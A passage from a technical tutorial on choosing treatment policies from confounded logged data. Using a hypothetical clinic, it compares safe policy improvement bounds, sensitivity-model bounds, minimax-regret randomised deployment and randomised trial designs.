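Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and V the largest absolute value a policy could have. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as a rough planning horizon. The estimated gain comes from a model of the process fitted to the logs. If this gain exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement. Otherwise, the theorem only limits the possible loss.

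If V is fixed, the first term grows in proportion to the horizon, whereas the amount of data that importance weighting needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. SPIBB gains this advantage by assuming that the recorded state is complete, which lets it combine pieces of many different episodes.

The amount of data required is still enormous. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.95, so values lie between −20 and 20. In a problem with 25 states and four actions, limiting the loss to 1 at δ = 5% before seeing the estimated gain takes about 131 million observations of each state-action pair where the policy may depart from the baseline.

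*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces this requirement with a better proof. The original bound allows for an action that could lead to any of the S states, and estimating that many probabilities together takes many observations. The new proof replaces each such transition with a series of steps that have only two possible outcomes, such as whether the patient moves to state 1 and, if not, whether the patient moves to state 2. This replacement happens only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same. The required number of observations then grows with the logarithm of the number of states, instead of in proportion to it.

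| States | Observations per pair, original bound | Observations per pair, improved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 131 million | 73 million |
| 1,000 | 3.6 billion | 111 million |

Most organisations cannot reach even the improved numbers, so researchers tune N and accept a large ζ. SPIBB may well produce a good policy with a threshold of 100, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about it.

### Recent ways to use less data

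Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, combine observations from different states when the analyst knows that the same probability applies to all of them. If a robot is equally likely to slip on every square of an icy floor, ten observations on each of 100 squares provide 1,000 observations for estimating that probability. They also remove actions that could not be part of the best policy even if their outcomes were as favorable as possible.

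These changes reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100 in some of the five test problems. In three of them, however, the worst runs fell below the baseline. Combining observations made this worse because one bad estimate then affected many states. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 helped.

Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses stayed within the permitted ζ, but ζ was very large. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, ζ was about 41 with a threshold of 200 and 19 with a threshold of 1,000. If each round is worth at most one point either way, a loss of 41 is more than the 40-point difference between winning and losing every round. In a taxi-driving problem, ζ was about 2,895.

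SPIBB falls back on the baseline, which may itself be dangerous in some states. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses this by using the logs to calculate each action's worst-case probability of leading to a state that the analyst has marked as unsafe. The method then forbids actions above a chosen risk, even if the baseline would take them. The analyst must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

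In four test problems, with 1,000 runs for each experiment, this safeguard improved both the average result and the average of the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. In a version of Pac-Man, the worst 1% of runs with the safeguard did better than the average run without it. The thresholds for following the baseline were only 3 or 7 observations, and with 3 observations the method's 90% confidence interval for a single transition probability extends at least 0.7 in each direction. Much of the improvement on small datasets probably came from the analyst's knowledge of the unsafe states and possible transitions.

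The method removes forbidden actions from the baseline and spreads their probability over the permitted ones. Its improvement guarantee is relative to this altered baseline, so an organisation would have to compare the learned policy with its current policy separately.

*Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) extends SPIBB to partially observed problems by using policies with limited memory. This can help when the recorded history makes up for what a single observation leaves out, but not when clinicians reacted to unrecorded symptoms.

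### Why counts and disagreement miss confounding

In World B, the clinic has 4,000 treated and 6,000 untreated patients, so both actions pass any threshold a researcher is likely to choose. SPIBB would estimate recovery at 60% with the drug and 50% without it, and would treat everyone. Sawarni and colleagues' learner would do the same with any bonus well below 0.05. The difference of 0.10 is about ten standard errors, so only policies that treat almost everyone look nearly as good. But treating everyone would lower the recovery rate from 54% to 42%.

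With a million patients, the counts would be 100 times as large and the tolerance for near-optimal policies would be narrower, so these methods would be even less likely to fall back on current practice. The policies that appear near-optimal can all recommend the same treatment and still be wrong, because the same confounding distorts all their estimates.

The fallback can also fail, because SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities for each recorded state. If the baseline is a computer program that uses only the recorded state, the copy is exact. If it is a group of clinicians, the logs show only that they treated 40% of patients, and a program that treated a random 40% would lose their bedside judgement. If half of all patients in World B would recover without the drug, the recovery rate under the copy would be 0.4 × 0.42 + 0.6 × 0.50, or about 0.47, compared with 0.54 under the clinicians.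 To keep the baseline's recovery rate, the clinic has to return the decision to the clinicians.

### Deferring case by case with confounding bounds

An analyst can combine the sharp bounds from the marginal sensitivity model with a third option for each kind of patient, which is to leave the decision to the clinicians. The value of that option is the average logged outcome of all such patients, whatever the clinicians based their choices on. For patients with features x, the analyst recommends action a only if

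μ(a | x) · m + (1 − μ(a | x)) · m_Γ

is higher than that average. As before, m is the average outcome of the logged patients who received a, and m_Γ is the lowest average that the others could have had with it. If no action passes, the clinicians decide.

For mild cases at Γ = 1.8, the lowest recovery rate under treatment is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.852, against 0.840 under the clinicians, so the policy treats them all. For severe cases, it is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.167 = 0.220, against 0.240, so the policy defers. The lowest possible change in recoveries per 10,000 patients is:

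| Γ | Treat all mild cases | Treat all severe cases | Treat everyone | Best case-by-case policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +240 | +150 | +390 | Treat everyone, +390 |
| 1.5 | +150 | 0 | +150 | Treat all mild cases, +150 |
| 1.8 | +60 | −100 | −40 | Treat all mild cases, +60 |
| 2.2 | −60 | −191 | −251 | Leave all decisions to the clinicians, 0 |

Deferring on severe cases raises the breakdown value from 1.73 to 2.0. Unlike a rule based on counts, this rule defers whenever the allowed confounding makes harm possible, no matter how many patients the clinic adds. With no limit on Γ, it would always defer, because the bounds for each group would include zero.

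The figures in the table ignore sampling error. Accounting for it lowers the breakdown values to about 1.60 for "treat everyone" and 1.77 for treating all mild cases. An analyst who used the outcomes to decide where to defer also has to test the combined policy on separate records, or correct for having used the same records to choose and test it.

The deployment margin should depend on how much the policy changes. If the clinic extends treatment only to the 3,000 untreated mild patients and expects the same rates as before, its allowances for bad reactions and drift halve while switching costs stay the same, so the margin falls from 0.02 to 0.012. At Γ = 1.35, the lower limit for this policy is about +0.014, which exceeds the margin, so the clinic can deploy it. The lower limit for "treat everyone" is higher, about +0.018, but it is below that policy's margin of 0.02.

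## What withholding costs and what other decision rules advise

At Γ = 1.8, the case-by-case policy leaves the clinic's severe cases to the clinicians because treating them all could result in 100 fewer recoveries per 10,000 patients. However, it could also result in as many as 1,020 more. Of the treated severe cases, 30% recovered, so as many as 54% (1.8 times 30%) of the 3,000 untreated ones might have recovered on the drug, compared with the 20% that recovered without it. A rule based only on the lower limit of the gain ignores those 1,020 possible recoveries.

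### Three criteria for an interval that includes zero

In the clinic without severity data, the gain of "treat everyone" at Γ = 1.5 lies between −0.06 and +0.14, so the clinic abstains under the three-outcome rule. If the true gain is +0.14, keeping current practice has a regret (its shortfall from the best choice) of 0.14, or 1,400 recoveries per 10,000 patients. If the true gain is −0.06, treating everyone has a regret of 0.06, or 600 recoveries per 10,000.

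Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes three criteria for such decisions.

*Maximin* selects the option with the highest worst-case value. Current practice is worth 0.54, but "treat everyone" might be worth only 0.48, so the clinic keeps current practice. If the baseline's value is known, maximin keeps the baseline whenever the lower end of the interval is below zero. The lower-limit rule with a margin of zero is therefore maximin with an allowance for sampling error.

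*Minimax regret* selects the option with the smallest worst-case regret. If the clinic must choose one policy for everybody, it treats everyone, because its worst-case regret is then 0.06 rather than 0.14.

*Expected value* requires a prior, a probability distribution that expresses the organisation's beliefs about the gain. The organisation deploys if the average gain under the prior is positive. If the clinic considers every gain between −0.06 and +0.14 equally likely, the average is +0.04 and it treats everyone. If it thinks only the two extremes are possible, it keeps current practice only when it puts the probability of −0.06 above 70%.

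Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022) point out in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* that data do not update beliefs about the part of a problem they fail to identify, so more data of the same kind will not correct a poor prior about that part. Suppose one analyst expects that 45% of the clinic's untreated patients would have recovered on the drug, and another expects 55%. They would make opposite decisions, and a million more records of the same kind would not bring their estimates closer together.

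Maximin and minimax regret can also disagree when neither policy's value is known. With no limit on Γ, the value of "treat nobody" is between 0.30 and 0.70, and that of "treat everyone" is between 0.24 and 0.84. Maximin selects "treat nobody" because 0.30 exceeds 0.24. Minimax regret selects "treat everyone" because its largest regret is 0.46, compared with 0.54 for "treat nobody". Maximin gives no answer when both policies could have the lowest possible value at once, because every rule then has the same worst case. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023) explain this in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*.

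### Giving the candidate to 70% of patients

The clinic can reduce its largest regret further by applying "treat everyone" to a random share a of its patients and leaving the rest to the clinicians. If the true gain is +0.14, it misses (1 − a) × 0.14. If the true gain is −0.06, it loses a × 0.06. Increasing a lowers the first amount and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

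(1 − a) × 0.14 = a × 0.06, which gives a = 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.70.

The largest regret is then 0.042, or 420 recoveries per 10,000 patients. For any interval from L to U that includes zero, the share is U / (U − L) and the largest regret is −L·U / (U − L). For the severe cases at Γ = 1.8, the share is 1,020 / 1,120, or 91%.

| Γ | Largest regret if withheld | Largest regret if deployed to all | Share that minimises the largest regret | Largest regret at that share |
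|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.108 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.140 | 0.060 | 70% | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.120 | 60% | 0.072 |
| No limit | 0.300 | 0.300 | 50% | 0.150 |

Manski argues for such diversification because it limits the damage from either kind of mistake. It does so by incurring a moderate loss in every case. In World B, where the true gain is −0.12, a clinic that assumed Γ = 2 and deployed to 60% of its patients would lose 720 recoveries per 10,000 patients compared with keeping current practice.

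These shares do not account for the deployment margin. Subtracting the clinic's margin of 0.02 from both ends of the interval at Γ = 1.5 gives −0.08 to +0.12, which lowers the share to 60%. However, the clinic would pay any fixed switching costs in full at any share above zero.

A single random draw that deploys the candidate to everyone with probability 70% has the same average result as deploying it to 70% of patients. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2021) shows that the two are mathematically equivalent under minimax regret. In practice, the draw can still lead to a loss of 0.06 or a missed gain of 0.14, whereas the split limits the actual shortfall to 0.042.

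Minimax regret is only as sensible as the interval it uses. With no limit on Γ, the 50% share does not depend on the recovery rate among treated patients, so the clinic would apply the "treat everyone" policy to half of its patients even if none of the 4,000 treated patients had recovered.

### When sampling error also matters

The calculation above assumes that the ends of the interval are known. Jörg Stoye solved a version with sampling error in 2012, which *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) presents as a model with two parameters. The analyst has an estimate ĝ that is normally distributed around some centre, with standard error σ measuring the sampling error. The true gain can be anywhere within a distance k of that centre, so k measures the uncertainty that more data of the same kind would not remove. A rule specifies the share to deploy for every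 possible estimate, and minimax regret selects a rule that minimises the worst-case average regret over repeated samples.

If k is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, the organisation should deploy fully when the estimate is positive and not at all when it is negative, as if there were no confounding. If k is larger, an optimal rule is to deploy to nobody when the estimate is below −k\*, to everybody when it is above k\*, and in between to a share of

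(ĝ + k\*) / 2k\*, where k\* = k · (1 − 2Φ(−k\*/σ))

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The threshold of 1.25σ comes from a trade-off. Suppose an organisation follows the sign of the estimate, the centre is c, and the true gain has its lowest possible value, c − k. The organisation then wrongly deploys with probability Φ(c/σ), so its average regret is (k − c) · Φ(c/σ), which is k/2 when c is zero. A slightly higher c makes the mistake more likely but reduces the loss from it. If k exceeds σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, the first effect is stronger and average regret rises above k/2. Deploying to a share of the population prevents this. If k is smaller, the worst case is that an unlucky sample leads the organisation to reject a good candidate, and randomising does not help.

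In the clinic at Γ = 1.5, the midpoint of the interval is 0.04, k is 0.10 and σ is about 0.006. Since k is far above the threshold, k\* is almost equal to k and the share is again 70%. With only about 60 logged patients, σ would be about 0.08, and the clinic would follow the sign of the estimate. A larger dataset can therefore lead to more deliberate randomising, because sampling variation no longer spreads the risk.

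The rule also differs from a conventional test when estimates are weak. By the formula for k\*, an estimate one standard error above zero supports full deployment for any k up to 1.46 standard errors, although confounding of that size could make the true gain negative. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) calls the largest such k a decision-theoretic breakdown point. It approaches the usual breakdown point as the estimate grows, and is 2.10 standard errors when the estimate is two standard errors above zero.

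Qiu and Stoye applied the model to whether to raise the ability cut-off for an educational subsidy in Colombia, which goes to students above certain cut-offs for ability and family wealth. The data identify the subsidy's effect only at the existing cut-offs, so k depends on how fast the effect could change away from them. The estimated net benefit of raising the cut-off was about −$6,350 per affected student (standard error about $1,100). Qiu and Stoye tried nine combinations of a new cut-off and a limit on how fast the effect could change. The rule kept the existing cut-off in five of them and gave the higher one a share of 6% to 24% in the other four. The largest share came from an interval of about −$18,600 to +$5,900. Qiu and Stoye describe their limits on the rate of change as ad hoc.

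### More than one optimal rule

Yata extended Stoye's result to several estimates at once and to a broad class of assumptions about how they relate to the gain. The method finds the hardest case for the organisation by balancing the size of a possible gain against how easily the data would reveal it. As in Stoye's result, the optimal rule randomises only if the interval is wide relative to the sampling error. Yata applied the method to a programme that had built schools in 132 of 293 nominated villages in Burkina Faso. For a plausible range of assumptions, extending the programme to the top 20% of the remaining villages was not cost-effective.

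When k is above the threshold, Stoye's 2012 rule and Yata's rule deploy the candidate to a share Φ(ĝ / √(2k²/π − σ²)) of patients. In the clinic at Γ = 1.5 this is 69%, close to the 70% from the straight-line rule. But if the interval ran from +0.02 to +0.22, the straight-line rule would deploy fully, while the older Φ rule would withhold the candidate from 7% of patients, even though every gain in the interval is positive. Both rules have the same worst-case regret because the worst case arises when the interval's centre is zero, and the criterion does not penalise smaller losses elsewhere.

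Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that infinitely many rules are optimal when the interval is wide enough. They recommend the straight-line rule because it randomises over the narrowest range of estimates among the optimal rules they consider. They also prove that in this model no rule is inferior to another in every possible situation. An organisation therefore has to choose a criterion for comparing rules.

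### When plugging in estimated bounds is enough

The simplest way to use the formula U / (U − L) is to plug in estimates of L and U. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, August 2026) examines when this works. Standard large-sample theory is little help because sampling error vanishes while the interval keeps its width, so too many rules appear equally good. The paper instead lets the interval shrink at the same rate as the sampling error, a mathematical device that keeps both kinds of uncertainty in the analysis. Concentrating on the case where −L·U / (U − L) is largest, the paper shows that rules derived for normally distributed estimates, such as Stoye's, are approximately optimal for a much wider range of data.

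Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend plugging in the estimated bounds if the sampling error is tiny compared with the width of the interval. The clinic meets this condition at Γ = 1.5, because moving the midpoint by one standard error changes the share by only about three percentage points. If the sampling error and the width of the interval both matter, the organisation should use a rule that accounts for both.

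Plugging in estimates can also go wrong when a bound has a kink, for instance when it is the highest of several estimated lower limits. The highest of several noisy numbers tends to be too high. Christensen and colleagues recommend recalculating each option's worst-case regret in many bootstrap samples and choosing the option with the lowest average. They used 14 randomised trials of job training to decide whether to offer it to young people in Germany, and for some groups their method and the plug-in rule gave different recommendations. The clinic's lowest gain has a kink at exactly Γ = 1.5, where its formula changes, but with 10,000 patients the resulting error is less than 0.002.

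### Reasons to favour current practice

Minimax regret counts a recovery lost through a change of policy the same as a recovery that the change would have brought. Many people would hold a clinic more responsible for the first. If a loss caused by the change counts w times as much as a benefit forgone, the share becomes

U / (U − w·L).

At Γ = 1.5, a weight of 2 lowers the share from 70% to 54%. If the clinic must treat all patients alike, it switches back to current practice once w exceeds 2.33. The lower-limit rule corresponds to an infinite weight because it rejects any possible loss, whatever the possible gain.

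Predictability is another advantage of current practice. The clinic knows from its logs that current practice is worth 0.54, to within about 0.01. If it deployed the candidate to 70% of patients, the value could be anywhere from 0.498 to 0.638. An organisation that must stay above a fixed standard, say 0.52, has a good reason to avoid that uncertainty. This argument does not apply if the baseline is a policy that nobody has followed.

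Some mistakes are also hard to undo. If the clinic treated everyone for several years, its clinicians might lose the bedside judgement that makes current practice the better policy in World B. The clinic could keep current practice for another year and still switch later.

Finally, patients may object to a lottery. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment often prevent an organisation from splitting a population. If the organisation then has to choose one policy for all, its largest regret is the smaller of the two worst-case losses, as *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows. For the clinic this is 0.06 instead of 0.042, so equal treatment raises the worst-case loss by 180 recoveries per 10,000 patients. However, current practice may also treat similar patients differently, as in World A, where the clinicians already choose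 patients in effect at random without announcing it.

### Reasons to question the preference

Current practice may be harmful, and a rule that requires proof only for changes favors keeping it. Before the Women's Health Initiative, some doctors routinely prescribed hormones to prevent heart disease and others did not. With no convincing evidence either way, both groups would have continued under such a rule, although at least one was giving its patients the worse treatment.

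Manski similarly criticizes how medical researchers use hypothesis tests. By convention, they keep the existing treatment unless a trial shows a statistically significant advantage for the new one. They allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better, but a 10% to 20% chance of missing a better one. Manski points out that the theory of testing does not justify this imbalance or account for the size of the losses.

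At Γ = 1.2, the gain is between +0.012 and +0.100, or between −0.008 and +0.080 after subtracting the margin of 0.02. Under its written plan, the clinic abstains, which risks missing a net gain of 0.080 to avoid a possible net loss of 0.008. That choice makes sense only if the clinic considers losses at least ten times as important as gains. Under minimax regret, the clinic would give the candidate to 91% of patients.

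Strict maximin is even more protective. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that if an organisation chooses its rule before seeing any data, maximin generally permits it to keep the status quo whatever the data show. The lower-limit rule avoids this because it applies the worst case only to what the logs leave uncertain. It can still be too cautious if Γ is too high, as Kallus and Zhou's method was at the highest settings in the Women's Health Initiative experiment.

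Minimax regret can also lead to a rule that ignores the data. Guggenberger and colleagues study organisations that care about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average. Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 1, the baseline's median is known, and the only data come from a sample of people who received the new treatment. If the baseline's median is above 0.5, the only minimax-regret rule is never to switch, even if everyone in the sample had an excellent outcome. If the baseline's median is below 0.5, always switching is optimal. The result comes from judging a rule by its worst case over every conceivable distribution of outcomes, not from confounding, which is absent in this setting.

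### Which facts should change the decision

How long each mistake would last can matter more than the choice of criterion. Suppose the clinic sees 10,000 patients a year and Γ = 1.5. Multiplying each annual loss by the time the mistake would last, and by any extra weight on harm, gives the following shares:

| Circumstances | Largest loss from deploying to all | Largest loss from withholding | Minimax-regret share |
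|---|---|---|---|
| Either mistake lasts one year | 600 | 1,400 | 70% |
| Either mistake lasts one year, and harm counts double | 1,200 | 1,400 | 54% |
| The clinic can detect and reverse a bad deployment in three months, but would otherwise not revisit the question for three years | 150 | 4,200 | 97% |
| The clinic cannot reverse a deployment for ten years, but could revisit the question after one year | 6,000 | 1,400 | 19% |

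The calculation is rough because it assumes that the share deployed does not affect how soon the clinic discovers a mistake. But it suggests that the lower-limit rule is easier to defend when deployment is harder to reverse and when a clinic that abstains would get a better answer sooner.

The loss from delay depends on what would happen after the clinic abstains. The named person and deadline in the clinic's written plan limit that loss, because without them a delay meant to be temporary can last as long as a rejection.

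Scale multiplies both losses equally, so scale alone does not change the share. It matters if harm grows faster than the number of patients, for example because many bad reactions at once would overwhelm the hospital. Montiel Olea and colleagues' model also assumes that treating one person does not affect others, which would be wrong for a vaccine.

Monitoring shortens a bad deployment only if somebody can tell that it is bad. If the clinic switches every patient at once and the recovery rate falls from 54% to 50%, the cause could be the new policy or an influx of sicker patients. Deploying the policy to a random 70% of patients leaves the other 30% as a comparison from the same period.

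## Collecting data that can resolve the confounding

A clinic that applies a candidate policy to a random share of its patients limits its regret and collects the evidence missing from its logs. The logged choices are hard to interpret because clinicians made them for reasons nobody recorded. If the clinic makes some of those choices at random instead, it can learn from a few hundred patients what it could not learn from 10,000 logged ones.

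### Why random assignment removes hidden confounding

Suppose a computer uses a random number to give each patient the drug with some probability p, and records p. The probability may depend on the patient's age or the clinician's opinion. But among patients with the same p, the random number is unrelated to frailty or anything else that affects recovery. On average, the drug therefore goes to a fraction p of the patients who would recover on it and a fraction p of those who would not. We can then estimate how many patients would recover if everyone received the drug by counting each treated patient who recovers with a weight of 1/p.

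In World B, the usual weight of 2.5 was wrong because the clinicians favoured patients who would recover on the drug. If a computer had assigned the drug to 40% of all patients at random, about 40% of the patients who would recover on it would have received it, and 2.5 would have been correct. Kallus and Zhou note that an experimenter can always ensure there is no hidden confounding by controlling the assignment. Γ in the marginal sensitivity model is then 1 by design.

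The log has to store the probability the computer used to assign treatment. Suppose the computer follows the clinician's choice 95% of the time and reverses it otherwise. Patients the clinician wanted to treat have a 95% chance of treatment, and the rest have a 5% chance. If the log stores these figures, treated patients get weights of 1.05 or 20 and the estimate is right on average. If it stores only the overall treatment rate of 41%, most of the original confounding remains.

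### What a trial leaves open

Random assignment provides no evidence about actions that nobody tried. If a trial excludes patients over 80, the drug's effect on them is as uncertain as before. An analyst can learn little about a third dose from a trial of two without assuming something about how the effect changes with dose.

The people in a trial may also differ from those the policy will serve. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, points out that the usual theory of policy choice assumes the two populations are the same. Randomisation makes the arms of a trial comparable with each other but does not make the trial's hospitals similar to other hospitals.

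Short follow-up can miss delayed effects or give too much weight to early ones. In the hormone trial, for example, the estimated risk to the heart was highest in the first year.

Kallus and Zhou add that confounding can return if patients do not follow their assigned treatment, if outcomes are missing, or if the sites that take part are unusual. Suppose 300 patients receive the drug in a trial and 30 of them never come back. If 60% of the other 270 recovered, the recovery rate for all 300 lies between 54% (if none of the 30 recovered) and 64% (if all of them did), a range as wide as the drug's apparent effect.

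### Recording the missing variable

The clinic could instead find out what its clinicians notice at the bedside and record it for future patients. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2026) proposes a systematic way to do this. An algorithm selects pairs of cases for comparison, and the expert who makes the treatment decisions explains why the decisions differ. The researchers also report strong evidence of hidden confounding in electronic records from intensive care units.

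Suppose the clinicians in World B say they look for signs that a patient will tolerate the drug. The clinic adds a box for this to its form, and the clinicians tick it for exactly the 42% of patients who would recover on the drug. An analyst who computes separate propensities for patients with and without a tick then correctly estimates the value of "treat everyone" at 0.42. The clinic can also use the box in its policy by treating only patients who are likely to tolerate the drug.

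Recording a different variable might not improve the estimate. Living alone, the feature in the earlier benchmark, influenced who received the drug but not how treated patients fared. Adjusting for it therefore leaves the estimate at 0.60, however many patients the clinic adds. An analyst could not tell from the logs which of these two variables mattered, or whether a third was still missing, but a randomised trial does not require that knowledge.

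Recording the right variable can also expose a gap in coverage. If clinicians never treat patients with a certain warning sign, logs that record the sign will reveal this but will not show how those patients would respond to treatment.

### Choosing what to randomise

The calculations below assume that World A is the true one, so the gain of "treat everyone" is +0.06. They give the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a one-sided 5% test. For a trial with two equal arms, the number per arm is

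n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · [ r₁(1 − r₁) + r₀(1 − r₀) ] / (r₁ − r₀)²,

where r₁ and r₀ are the recovery rates in the two arms.

The simplest design randomises patients between whole policies. The clinic treats everyone in one arm and lets its clinicians decide in the other. With recovery rates of 0.60 and 0.54, the trial needs about 840 patients per arm. This design suits policies that make many decisions about the same patient, because the sample size does not depend on the number of decisions. With ten visits, only about one of the 10,000 logged patients had received every treatment that the candidate policy would give, but a trial would still need about 840 patients per arm if the two policies had values of 0.60 and 0.54.

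For a single decision, however, the comparison is wasteful. About 40% of patients in each arm get the drug either way, and their outcomes add noise without revealing anything about the difference between the policies. The clinic can avoid this by *randomising only where the policies disagree*:

1. The clinician examines the patient and records the intended action.
2. If the candidate policy recommends the same action, the clinician carries it out.
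3. If it recommends a different one, a computer chooses between the two at random and stores the probability.
4. The analyst multiplies the average effect of following the candidate in these cases by the share of patients for whom the policies disagreed. The result is the gain.

In the clinic, the policies disagree about the 60% of patients whom clinicians would leave untreated. Among these patients, the recovery rates are 0.60 with the drug and 0.50 without it, so the effect is 0.10 and the trial needs about 303 patients per arm. To find about 606 such patients, the clinic would have to see about 1,010 patients, which would take less than six weeks at 10,000 patients a year.

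This trial would estimate the gain with a standard error of about 0.024, four times that of the best estimate from the 10,000 logs, but its estimate would be centred on the true gain in either world. In World B, about 30% of the patients given the drug would recover, compared with 50% of the others. That difference is about five of its own standard errors below zero, so the clinic would almost certainly recognise the harm that its logs did not show.

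The design works only if clinicians record the same decisions they would have made without the trial. A clinician who knows that writing "no drug" leads to the drug half the time may write "drug" for borderline patients. The trial would then measure the effect in a different group, and the recorded share of disagreements would be too low. Hiding the assignment until the clinician has recorded a choice helps, but clinicians can still anticipate what might follow from each choice.

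*Adding small known randomness to the current policy* exposes fewer patients at once. If the computer gives the drug to a random 10% of the patients whom clinicians would leave untreated, about 166 patients need to receive it this way. The clinic has to see about 2,760 patients in all, because the small treated group limits the precision of the comparison. At 5%, about as many need to receive the drug (157), but the clinic has to see about 5,220 patients.

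*Randomised encouragement* leaves the final decision to the clinicians. Suppose an on-screen message suggests the drug for a random half of patients and raises the treatment rate from 40% to 60%. If the drug raises recovery by 0.10 among the extra patients treated, the overall recovery rate rises only from 54% to 56%, and the clinic needs about 7,650 patients per arm to detect the difference. The result measures the value of the message. It leaves the interval for "treat everyone" at −0.18 to +0.22, as in the earlier example of the two clinicians, because 40% of patients go untreated even with the message.

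A *staged rollout* introduces the candidate one ward or hospital at a time. If the order is random, analysts can compare wards that have switched with wards that have not, over the same months. Comparing each ward before and after its own switch would mix the policy's effect with any trend over time. Patients in the same ward also tend to have similar outcomes, so each patient adds less information. With k patients per ward and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the trial needs 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as many patients as it would if outcomes were independent. If half the wards switch while the other half wait, and each ward has 100 patients with a correlation of 0.003, the trial needs about 1,090 patients per arm.

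| Design | Patients the clinic must see | Patients newly given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Whole policies | 1,680 | 504 |
| Disagreements only, 50% given the drug | 1,010 | 303 |
| Disagreements only, 10% given the drug | 2,760 | 166 |
| Encouragement that raises treatment from 40% to 60% | 15,300 | 1,530 |
| Half of the wards switch, 100 patients per ward | 2,180 | 650 |

All of these figures are for showing that the gain is above zero. With 303 patients per arm, the clinic would have only about an even chance of showing that the gain is above its margin of 0.02. It would need about 680 per arm for an 80% chance. The clinic could lower the margin, and so the sample size, by counting bad reactions in the trial's outcome.

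The clinic can also choose a sample size that limits the worst-case average regret of the decision it makes after the trial, an approach Opocher reviews. If the clinic adopts the candidate whenever the estimated effect is positive, this regret is about 0.17 times the standard error of the estimated gain. That is about 41 recoveries per 10,000 patients with 303 patients per arm, and about 100 with 50 per arm. Even the larger figure is far below the 420 that remained when the clinic used its logs with Γ = 1.5 and gave the candidate to 70% of patients. A trial can therefore be worth running even if it is too small to satisfy a conventional power calculation.

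### Combining a small trial with large logs

The safest use of the logs is to make the trial more precise. In the version of the clinic that records severity, mild cases recover much more often than severe ones, with or without the drug. If the analyst compares patients within each severity group, the trial needs about 192 patients per arm instead of 303. Any model that predicts outcomes from features recorded before treatment can provide a similar benefit. The analyst can train it on confounded logs, because random assignment ensures that its errors affect both arms alike.

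*Observationally Informed Adaptive Causal Experimental Design* (2026) goes further and designs the experiment to correct a model learned from the confounded logs. Its premise is that such a model often captures the overall pattern of outcomes despite its bias, so the experiment should estimate the bias instead of learning the whole pattern again. For example, if the logs show that recovery on the drug falls with age in a complicated way, and hidden confounding shifts the whole curve by a constant amount, the trial only has to estimate that amount. The approach helps less if the bias is as complicated as the pattern.

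The clinic could instead take its control group from the logs, which is riskier but needs only a quarter as many patients as the randomised comparison. It already knows that 50% of untreated patients recover, so it could give the drug to about 152 patients whom its clinicians would leave untreated and compare their recovery rate with the logged one. But if this year's patients are healthier and 55% would recover untreated, the comparison would overstate the drug's effect by five percentage points, half the effect the clinic hopes to find.

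Averaging the two sources can be even worse. In World B, the trial would give an estimate of about −0.20 for the effect on untreated patients, with a standard error of 0.039, and the logs give +0.10, with a standard error of 0.010. The standard formula weights each estimate by its precision, so the logs get 94% of the weight and the combined estimate is +0.08. The formula accounts only for sampling error, so it gives the biased logs more weight as they grow.

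Some analysts first test whether the trial and the observational data agree. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) develops a test for hidden confounding that compares a mean from each source, and cites earlier work that used a chi-square test to decide whether to combine the two sources. But a small trial can miss a bias that matters. If the drug had no effect on the untreated patients, the estimate from the logs would still be +0.10, and a two-sided 5% test with 303 patients per arm would miss the discrepancy about a third of the time. In those cases, the analyst would combine the estimates and approve an ineffective drug.

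Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) prove a more general limit in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*. Experimental data can show that an estimate from observational data is wrong, but in general cannot show that it is right. Using experimental data to remove the bias also requires an assumption about how smoothly the necessary correction varies between different kinds of people. Suppose the clinic runs its trial only on mild cases and finds that the logs were accurate for them. The logs could still be badly wrong for severe cases, because clinicians may have relied on other signs when treating them.

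Fawkes and colleagues make such an assumption by modeling the correction with a Gaussian process, which treats similar patients as likely to need similar corrections. If the assumption holds, the method produces intervals that contain the true effect with high probability, even for people unlike those in the experiment. The clinic would have to decide whether a correction for mild cases is informative about severe ones, and only knowledge of how clinicians made their choices could justify using it that way.

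### Testing an assumed Γ

A trial can also test the allowance for confounding. If the clinic's planned Γ of 1.2 is correct, at least 52% of the untreated patients would have recovered on the drug. If a trial gave the drug to 303 such patients and only 30% recovered, as in World B, the clinic would have to reject a Γ of 1.2. With sampling error taken into account, Γ would have to be at least about 1.7.

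If about 60% of them recovered, as in World A, the result would be compatible with any Γ. The trial, like the test by De Bartolomeis and colleagues, provides only a lower bound on Γ.

Once the clinic has randomised the patients on whom the policies disagree, it no longer needs Γ to judge "treat everyone". The lower bound is useful for other candidate policies evaluated on the same logs, such as one for patients the trial excluded. If the trial has shown that the clinicians' hidden reasons were influential, a low Γ for those patients would be hard to defend.

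### Vasopressin for septic shock

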